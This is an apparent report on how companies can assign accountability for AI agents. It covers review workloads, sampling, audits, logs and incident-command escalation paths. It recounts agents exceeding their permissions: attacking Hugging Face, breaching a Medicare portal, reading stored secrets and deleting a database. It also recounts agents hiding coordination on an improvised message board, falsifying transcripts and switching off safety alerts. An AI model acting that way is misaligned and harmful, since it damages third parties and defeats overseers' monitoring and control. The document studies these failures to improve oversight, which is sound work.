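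The available quality measures showed no sudden harm. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers had no data on incidents or on how hard the code would be to maintain, and a rare disaster like the lost database would hardly affect these measures. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so other firms may see a smaller rise in output.

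It is less clear whether each AI-written change takes more effort to review. A study by He and colleagues found that these changes took about 20% longer between first human review and completion, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Neither result suggests that the effort of reviewing code has fallen nearly as fast as the effort of writing it.

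When no person has reviewed a change, the developer who submitted it is the obvious one to answer for it, but she may not understand it well enough to do so. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said that code authors were unable to explain or justify their changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often.

### When only senior engineers can approve

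Some companies may respond by reserving approval for their most experienced people. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that Amazon, after a series of outages, required a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level colleague. Amazon told Fortune (2026) in March that it had no such requirement. It also said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. According to Fortune, Amazon traced the incident involving AI to an engineer who followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

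Whether or not Amazon adopted the rule, none of these accounts includes an estimate of the time it takes. The output at the company He and colleagues studied allows a rough one. If a senior engineer signs off the work of four colleagues, and each opens 44 pull requests a month, she has 176 to read. At an assumed ten minutes each, they take 29 hours, about a fifth of her working time. At the earlier rate of 21 pull requests per colleague, this would have taken 14 hours, so the rule takes more time as the tools it is meant to control increase output.

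### How much one person can answer for

A manager's *span of control* is the number of people who report directly to her. With a span of ten, 1,000 employees need 100 managers, those managers need ten more above them, and those ten report to one person at the top. The cloud company has put 1,000 agents under its head of infrastructure. If he spent his whole 35-hour week on them, he would have about two minutes for each. With 30,000 agents, he would have about four seconds for each.

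Unlike employees, identical agents can be examined together. If all 1,000 use the same model, instructions and permissions, the supervisor has one arrangement to understand. If they use 50 different sets of tools and credentials, he has 50 arrangements and 1,225 possible pairs, and some arrangements may be dangerous only in combination. His workload therefore depends more on how varied the agents are than on how many there are, so a company can let him supervise more agents by keeping them standard.

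*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a discussion of this problem among 22 practitioners and academics at a software conference in Germany in July 2026. The group firmly agreed that a person must always be accountable. One participant, speaking from a legal perspective, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish." But another argued that people would not accept a single person answering for a huge system, and saw two alternatives: the firm that supplies the AI pays for the damage, or the company employs enough staff to oversee the system properly.

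This was one 90-minute discussion that spent less time on accountability for autonomous decisions than on other topics. It shows that experienced people have this doubt, but not how many do. The alternatives also have drawbacks. A supplier that accepted liability would presumably charge for it, and could not see most of what the deployer's agents were connected to. Overseeing every action could require the 200 people calculated above.

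The group also discussed an option that would take less work. One participant thought someone could remain responsible for a component without knowing how it worked inside, provided it was contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside. The head of infrastructure could then answer for the storage agents without following each repair, as long as they could reach only storage and he could see how often they deleted something. He could no longer answer for them on that basis if one of them found a token for the whole account, as the PocketOS agent did.

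In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that, at frontier model developers, whoever directs a piece of work and accepts its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. But they think it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer every question about the work, so they require only that somebody on the team understands each important aspect. This is more realistic for a large system than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires the same person to have both the accountability and the understanding, but it means that the person who knows of a danger may not be the one who decides.

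### Reviewing less

A company that cannot review everything has to choose what to leave out. For the 1,000 agents, the table compares approving every request with four ways of reviewing less. The shares and times are invented, and the staff numbers assume 35-hour weeks with 80% of the time spent reviewing.

| Method | Assumption | Staff | Who answers for what no person reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
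| Approve every request | 4 minutes each | 200 | Nothing is left out |
| Tiers by risk | 20 minutes for the riskiest 1%, 4 minutes for the next 9%, none for the rest | 28 | Whoever set the tiers |
| Sampling | 10% of actions, 4 minutes each, checked afterwards | 20 | Whoever allowed the rest to go ahead on a sample |
| Approval of policies | 200 policies, 4 hours each every quarter | 2 | Whoever approved the policy |
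| AI reviewer | Passes 5% of requests to people, 10 minutes each | 25 | Whoever chose the AI reviewer and decided what it must pass on |

Sorting changes into tiers lets reviewers spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon planned temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that can directly affect customers. The architects' group would sort decisions by criticality, meaning uncertainty combined with the difficulty of changing course later. By that standard, a routine deletion with a tested backup could go ahead, while an unfamiliar change to permissions would wait for a person to review it.

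The person who sets the tiers can fairly answer for the unreviewed actions if she had time to consider the tiers and could change them later. But a team that wants its agents to work quickly has a reason to call their actions low-risk, so someone outside the team should approve the tiers, and the company should check some actions from the lowest-risk tier.

*Sampling* is good at finding common failures. If a share f of cases is faulty and the company checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

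1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that when a quarter of the cases are faulty, checking 17 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty case. When 5% are faulty, it takes 90 checks. For a fault in one action in 10,000, it would take about 46,000 checks, equivalent to reviewing every request that the 1,000 agents make in nearly four days. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault she sees, so real samples would have to be larger.

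The sampled reviews can wait until morning, so the company needs no night shift and no agent has to stop. But with a 10% sample, nine in ten dangerous deletions would go unreviewed, and the reviewer would see the rest only after they had happened. Sampling suits actions that someone can undo. Whoever decides to rely on it for permanent deletions has accepted that some will go wrong, and should have to say so in advance.

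*Approving policies* replaces thousands of small decisions with a few large ones. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at Extreme Networks recommends that people check outcomes and whether the agents stayed within their limits. He describes two agents that each repair a network at night without telling anyone. The first works within approved limits and leaves a full record. The second also makes three broader changes that nobody notices in the morning, because its constraints didn't require it to flag them. The example is invented and comes from a vendor's employee, but it illustrates the main danger of a policy, which is that it controls only what its writer thought of.

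Whoever approved the policy is responsible for actions within it. If an agent breaks the policy and the software allows it, the software's owner is also responsible. Policies also need maintenance. The architects used "harness" to mean all the instructions, checks and company rules around a model, and one said that nobody knew how to assure its quality. People can inspect the output, but good results may only mean that the tasks were easy. The two staff in the table are therefore probably too few, though the company could employ ten times as many and still save most of the cost of approving every request.

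*AI reviewers* can read every request. In Anthropic's test, its model caught 89% of the dangerous commands and the human testers caught 13.6%. If those rates held at the cloud company and 1% of its 500 requests an hour were bad, the model would let through about 13 bad requests a day, and people working alone would let through about 104. The company would be paying 200 people mainly to have a human name on each decision. But the commands in that test were clearly dangerous, and the model might do much worse on harmful requests that look ordinary.

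An AI reviewer may also save less human time than the table suggests. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI for review. Most of those asked said it made their reviews better and faster, yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, possibly because heavy workloads had led them to try it. 54% said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, so a careful reviewer still had to check for them.

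The person who chose the AI reviewer can answer for its misses only if she knows roughly how often they happen. She would need to test it with planted requests, as she would test a human reviewer, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. She should also have people check some of the requests it approved, because checking only the ones it flags would reveal its false alarms but not the deletions it wrongly allowed.

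Another way to reduce reviewers' work is to make authors check their own work before asking for a review. Of 14 measures that did not depend on AI reviewers, this was the one developers in the survey most often put among their two most helpful. It moves some of the work to the author and makes her more likely to be able to explain the change. Newman and colleagues point out that the survey shows which measures developers find helpful, not whether those measures improve reviews.

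### Logs and audits

A signed record of delegation needs few people to run it once it works. If each of the 1,000 agents takes 100 actions an hour and each record is 5 kilobytes, the logs grow by about 4.4 terabytes a year, which costs very little to store compared with 200 salaries. If the storage service checks three signatures for each action, it verifies about 83 signatures a second, which an ordinary server can manage.

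Having people read the logs would cost far more. At 30 seconds an entry, 833 people would have to be reading at any given time to keep up. The company therefore needs software that can pick out the few entries that matter, and someone responsible for the entries it leaves out. It also has to make every service reject unsigned commands and retire every old token, which could take its engineers months. The logs may also contain customer data that the company must protect.

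Audits need more people, but the number doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, independent auditors choose an important piece of work and question the team responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem.

They expect the overhead to be modest. Suppose two auditors each spend 40 hours preparing for an audit, then meet four contributors for the suggested maximum of 90 minutes. Seventeen audits a quarter would take about 1,500 hours, or the time of three or four full-time staff. The pauses could be a much larger burden. If one audit in four failed, about four would fail each quarter, and each failure could hold up a release.

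A pause may stop a dangerous model from reaching users, but it may also delay a security fix. The company could let urgent fixes go out under a senior manager's name and audit them afterwards, though it would have to limit the exception to keep teams from calling every late project urgent.

### Why small firms pay more

A firm with ten agents, each asking for approval once every two hours, receives five requests an hour. At 4 minutes each, the requests take up only a third of one reviewer's time, but someone has to be on duty at all hours to answer them. That takes about five people, or one reviewer for every two agents, compared with one for every five at the cloud company.

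Independent checks are also harder for small firms to arrange. A bank can separate its business units, risk function and internal audit, but in a firm with four engineers, the person who checks a permission probably helped to write it. The firm could hire an outside auditor, but the auditor would have to learn how its systems work, which takes almost as long for ten agents as for a hundred.

The firm could share a night desk with other small companies, although the reviewers would know less about each customer's systems. It could also switch the agents off at night, or limit them to actions that someone can undo by morning. For a firm this size, the last option is probably the best value. The firm loses some overnight work, but one engineer can approve permanent deletions in the morning, when she can ask the other three what is on the volume.

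## Can a failure be traced, and does it reach someone in time?

A firm that allows its agents only reversible work at night still has to find out when one of them does something else. The cloud company's customer would want to know whether the company can trace the deletion to its source, and whether a warning could have reached someone with the power to stop the agents beforehand. A company can have either ability without the other. If it keeps a complete log that nobody reads until morning, it can trace the deletion but gets no warning. An engineer who hears an alarm and switches everything off may never learn what went wrong.

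### Finding the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can trace a failure from its log. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on real-world questions. A model reads the question and the log, then names the agent at fault and the step where it made the *decisive error*. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors meet this test, the earliest is treated as the decisive one.

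People also find it hard to trace failures. Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. The table averages their results, giving equal weight to automatically generated systems and one hand-built system, and to tests where GPT-4o did and did not have the correct answer to the original question.

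| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time until an error appears | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the step with the decisive error was less than three points better than guessing. On the hand-built system's longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero. They were more useful for finding patterns across many of that system's failures. Each method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, which would help an owner decide what to repair first.

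OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, did not consistently improve on GPT-4o. These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher, but investigators still had trouble with long logs in August 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, studied about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents. The transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They also found that the agents under investigation had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. Investigators therefore need logs that the agents can't edit, and signing the entries can help.

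### From a faulty step to a responsible person

Suppose a better model read the cloud company's logs and identified agent A's choice of repair ticket 812 as the decisive error. The company would know what to fix, but not who should answer for the error. The model can only choose among the steps in the logs, which don't include the head of infrastructure's earlier decision to grant the permission to delete or a manager's decision to run the agents overnight.

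The definition is also debatable. Agent B's deletion was decisive as well, since the database would have survived if B had checked whether anyone was using it. Picking the earliest error is sensible for debugging, but an investigator might care more about the last point at which someone could have prevented the loss. To trace a step to a person, the company needs a record of who set up each agent, what they knew about it and what they had the authority to change.

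The trail can also break between firms, even if each keeps a complete log. Suppose A asks a storage contractor's agent to finish the repair. The cloud company's log shows a request leaving at 2:58. The contractor's log shows a job starting at 2:59 under its own job number, and the storage service's log shows a delete command from the contractor's account at 3:04. If no identifier appears in all three logs, the investigator has to match the entries by time, which won't work if the contractor started forty jobs that minute. One of the firms may also have deleted its logs or may refuse to share them. A signed chain of grants would supply the missing identifier if all three firms used it.

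### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do. Staff had received warnings for weeks.

Most public information about those warnings comes from OpenAI's own technical report of 26 August. METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour, but their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* mostly retell OpenAI's report, so they don't confirm it independently.

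In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to be isolated left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. This was OpenAI's own research, so someone there could have paused it. OpenAI doesn't identify the team, or say whether it could stop a run or whom it told. Those details affect who should answer for what happened, which could be a manager who dismissed the team's report or whoever designed a process that gave the team nobody to report to. A rule requiring a safety case before training could continue would at least have given someone a reason to ask the team what it had seen.

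On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff then advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the run. "Advised" is OpenAI's word, while Axios writes "determined" and The Next Web writes "decided". If the staff had the final say, they are responsible for letting the run continue. If they only gave advice, somebody else made the decision, perhaps the researcher in charge of the evaluation. OpenAI doesn't say who that was or why the staff thought the run could go on. The alert had reached people on duty and they had found its source, so better detection would not have helped.

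Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and it went down. Responders investigated the next day, found a serious compromise and took the service offline. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Responders had found a message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May, but this information evidently had not reached those leaders.

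OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Whoever approved the restart could have prevented the attack by waiting, but OpenAI doesn't name that person or say what they knew about the earlier warnings.

### The attack and its discovery

By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used a new message board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

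OpenAI could have ended the evaluation at any time, but by its own account it didn't know about the attack. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems but couldn't switch them off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company used software to check its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. Whoever chose to leave them out may bear more responsibility than anyone who was on call that weekend, but the paper doesn't identify that person.

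Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. The refusals that OpenAI quotes appear in the agents' private reasoning or in messages to other agents. A channel for alerting a person might have helped. But OpenAI could hardly have relied on it, because other agents noted the same problem and joined anyway.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Before then, starting at about 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline doesn't show who received the alert or when anyone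 took charge.

OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and neither could be sure what had happened until they compared records. The public accounts don't say when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name, or whether it could have recognised the source earlier.

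Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the attack. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post of the same day uses "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

Outside investigators may fill some of the gaps. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and The Next Web reports that 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. To assign responsibility, investigators would also need to establish who received each warning and what power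 they had to act on it.

### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent, researching medical spending for an internal test, got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It opened some files it had no permission to read, but the harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

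The more serious failure was in notifying the agency. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | The agent got in on 19 June. By 12 August, OpenAI had found and documented the breach in a review of past runs |
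| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew, but Services Australia did not |
| 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days | OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | News of the breach reached the minister's office, then the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

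For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw that only the agency could repair, and the agency didn't know about it. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Naming an owner inside OpenAI would have solved this only if that owner also had a duty to notify the agency. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

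The choice of channel made the delay worse. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, Anthony Albanese called both the timing and the manner of the notification unacceptable. But the agency had set up that inbox for such reports and checked it once a day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government will also investigate why its own systems missed the intrusion.

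Services Australia has been slow to report its own breaches too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator from 2018–19 to 2024–25. The agency reported 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. Many organisations seem to want to finish investigating before they report a problem, so a fixed deadline would probably speed up reporting more than asking them to be prompt.

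The EU AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents, but it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web points out that the duty applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models once those models are on the market. The internal model behind most of the attack was never put on the market. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this.

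### What the developers changed

OpenAI's main remedy is to centralise its response to incidents. It is expanding its existing incident plan to cover misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. The new procedure will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. OpenAI's public account does not name the people who made several of these decisions in June and July, but the new plan should at least make clear inside the company who is responsible for them.

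Software that checks the models' reasoning and actions now alerts staff, and OpenAI aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

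This rule makes stopping the default. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real, so if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the new rule would have required them to pause the evaluation. On 19 July, if sending the alert and assessing it had each taken half an hour, the pause would have come by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents began reading the stored secrets.

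OpenAI also claims, from looking back at records of the incident, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It says it used what it learned from its investigation to make a monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it had an advantage on this incident that it wouldn't have on the next. Whether a page would have stopped the attack also depends on what the person who received it did.

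OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added a disclosure process in September. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer, particularly when they involve third parties. The delay may be reasonable for publication, but the affected organisation needs to hear much sooner. Kwon promised immediate notification and regular updates in such cases, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

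Earlier detection times provide a baseline for judging these changes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian report on the six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework, gives dates for two of them, which OpenAI discovered after ten and 22 days. If the new monitoring works, comparable incidents should come to light within hours.

OpenAI is also still searching old runs for incidents it missed. In October it said publicly that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have models review about 50 petabytes of data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The review shows that OpenAI can find such incidents months later, but not that it can catch them as they happen.

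An incident that OpenAI disclosed in October shows how the remedies could fail. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that agents working on two internal coding tasks weakened and switched off alerts from a system meant to flag misbehaving models. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. A 30-minute limit that starts with an alert doesn't help if the alert never arrives, so the monitor should regularly signal that it is working, and staff should treat a missing signal as an alarm. The agents also mustn't be able to change the monitor's settings.

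Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In response, the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it reported in August 2026 in "Improving our alignment and security efforts". A pause prevents incidents while it lasts and gives staff time to make repairs, but it doesn't determine whom a monitor should call once training resumes.

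### One person in command

Engineers who run large online services have dealt with a similar problem for years. Many use a form of incident command, a system that began in firefighting. One person, the incident commander, makes the decisions and assigns the work. Others make the repairs and keep customers informed, and even a more senior manager is supposed to go through the commander.

To hand over the role, the commander must tell her successor what has happened and what remains undecided, and she stays in charge until he confirms that he has taken over. If the first person called doesn't acknowledge an alert within a few minutes, software calls the next person on the list.

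On 27 June, a commander would have had to decide whether to let the run continue, and to record why. She might still have decided wrongly, but her record would have been available on 5 July, when the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board. A commander on 7 July could also have refused to restart the evaluations until someone explained the earlier alert.

OpenAI's published rule is less definite about who is in charge. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem. Each of the three teams on a call could wait for another to act, which can also happen when two people share the final say in a responsibility matrix. OpenAI says it is clarifying who has the right to make these decisions, and naming one person for each shift would settle that question.

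Incident command is also designed around how fast people can respond. When a deletion is as fast as the one at PocketOS, software has to hold the delete command or stop the agent first, and the incident commander then decides what to do.

### A path for the database

The cloud company could write down a path like this for the command to delete volume 7f3a:

| Time | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
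| 3:04 | The storage service detects that a customer is using the volume. It holds the deletion, suspends agents A and B, and pages the on-call engineer | Software, under a rule approved by the head of infrastructure |
| 3:09 | If she hasn't acknowledged the page, the system calls a second engineer | Whoever acknowledges first becomes commander |
| 3:14 | If neither has answered, the system calls the head of infrastructure | He becomes commander if he answers |
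| 3:19 | If nobody has answered, the system suspends every agent that can delete storage | Software, under the same rule |
| 3:34 | Unless she has established that the alarm was false, the commander suspends all the repair agents | The commander, without consulting anyone |
| 4:04 | If the customer has lost data, or may have, a colleague phones the customer's emergency contact and says when the next update will come | The commander |
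| 8:00 | The night commander briefs the day commander, who confirms that he has taken over | Both, with their names in the log |
| Before a restart | The company explains the cause and tests the repair | The head of infrastructure, with the risk officer able to refuse |

If an agent gets around the storage service's check, the commander can still limit the damage by stopping the other agents and starting to recover the data.

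The automatic suspension at 3:19 exists because several people can miss a call for the same reason. If each of the three independently misses 10% of night calls, the chance that all three miss the same call is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if they all rely on a paging app that fails one time in 100, the chance that nobody answers rises to about 1.1%. The suspension therefore must not depend on that app.

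The call at 4:04 applies the lesson of the Medicare case. The company would tell the customer what it knows within an hour, even if it can't yet explain the deletion. It should phone a contact that the customer has agreed to staff overnight, and keep trying until a person confirms receiving the message. An email to a general support address wouldn't count. When the agents belong to several firms, their contracts should list these contacts and let any firm demand a suspension, since the firm that notices a problem may not control the agent causing it.

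The on-call engineer has to be able to stop the agents without fearing that a false alarm will count against her. Suppose suspending all the repair agents for an hour costs the company $5,000, and letting a real problem continue for that hour would cost $500,000. If the suspension would prevent that whole loss, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of a real problem is above 1%. An engineer whose manager complains about every unnecessary stop will wait for much stronger evidence. The company can review her decisions afterwards, but it should judge them by what she knew at the time.

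The company should also rehearse the path, because phone numbers may go out of date when staff leave. It could run an unannounced drill once a month, using one of the dummy deletions that test its reviewers, and time each step. Some drills should include an unanswered page or a monitor that has stopped reporting. If the dummy agent is still running at 3:19, the company has found a fault in the path without losing a customer's data.

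## Does naming an individual improve conduct or supply someone to blame?

The cloud company's escalation path specifies when the on-call engineer must suspend the agents and makes the head of infrastructure accountable for the restart. Many companies have decided much less. A Wharton School survey published in October 2026 asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI agent. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter named the employee using the agent, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders this question, they most often say they have never thought about it (reported in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố,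 ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*).

Different answers about who is responsible could be right for different companies. But it is a problem if the employee, her manager and the risk team at one company each expect one of the others to be responsible. The published percentages can't show how often that happens.

ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites two surveys from 2025. In one, by the work-management software company Asana, a third of 2,025 office workers in the US and UK did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. In the other, by Wharton, a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. Some of those enterprises may have had an owner for each system without having one for AI as a whole, but that does little for an employee who can't find out who the owner is.

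Whom a company holds responsible affects what it fixes. Entrepreneur relays a case from a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. If the retailer holds only the employee responsible, it may retrain her but still let the next employee send mass emails without a check. If it also holds responsible whoever gave the AI access to the mailing system, it has a reason to limit that access.

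### Do people check more when they must answer for the result?

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the classic experiment in favour of naming. Volunteers did a simulated flight task using a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The benefit depended on what people had to answer for, so a head of infrastructure who answers only for the cost of repairs will probably focus on that cost.

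Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly scenarios in which they could miss a problem or follow a false cue. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis that cites the 2000 experiment, notes that little research has examined accountability when people work with automation instead of with one another.

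A newer test suggests that feeling responsible isn't enough. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with help from a dashboard described as an assessment tool. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, which participants could discover only by opening the detailed pages. One group received basic instructions. A second also learned that similar systems make errors. The third learned that European data-protection law obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

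The third group felt more responsible than the basic group (3.50 out of 5 compared with 2.64) but didn't check more, whereas the group warned about errors did. People who checked more, by spending longer on the detailed pages, tended to choose more of the suitable applicants (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43). Similarly, in an earlier flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues summarise, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better than people who were only prompted to verify it.

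With about 30 people in each group, Kupfer and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit from responsibility. The participants also had little to fear from explaining themselves to a researcher. Even so, a company shouldn't expect an engineer to check more just because her name is on the form. It should also show her how the agents fail, for example with the last ten storage volumes they mislabelled.

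Naming the agent may do harm. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which 1,261 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Some believed an unnamed AI tool had written the documents, some a human colleague called Alex, and some an AI team member called Alex-3. The label made little difference across the 813 responses the researchers counted as reliable. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee checked Alex-3's work 16% less intensively than the tool's, and relied more on other people to catch the errors. This subgroup result needs repeating, but 23% of the managers said their company already listed agents on its organisation chart.

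Cost affected managers' decisions to request a further review more than the label did. In the control group, 98% asked for one when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost. A named owner has the same reason to skip extra checks if their department pays for them.

### What regulators know about named managers

Official evaluations of the UK's Senior Managers regime are favourable, but they rest heavily on what firms say about themselves. In December 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that about 95% of those it surveyed thought the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. The respondents worked at firms that the regulator supervises and that had spent a lot of money on complying. The Financial Conduct Authority's 2019 review of banks found that they took the regime seriously but often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like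 in their own business, and banks that can't explain this are poor judges of whether breaches have become rarer.

Stronger evidence would come from comparing misconduct at banks, which joined the regime in 2016, with misconduct at the firms that joined in 2019, using cases that weren't self-reported. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a firm with named managers might also detect more of its misconduct.

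The regime has made one executive answer for a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to them. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank had adequate assurance of its supplier's readiness. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurances without testing them now has reason to worry about a similar fine, but one case can't show whether other managers have become more careful.

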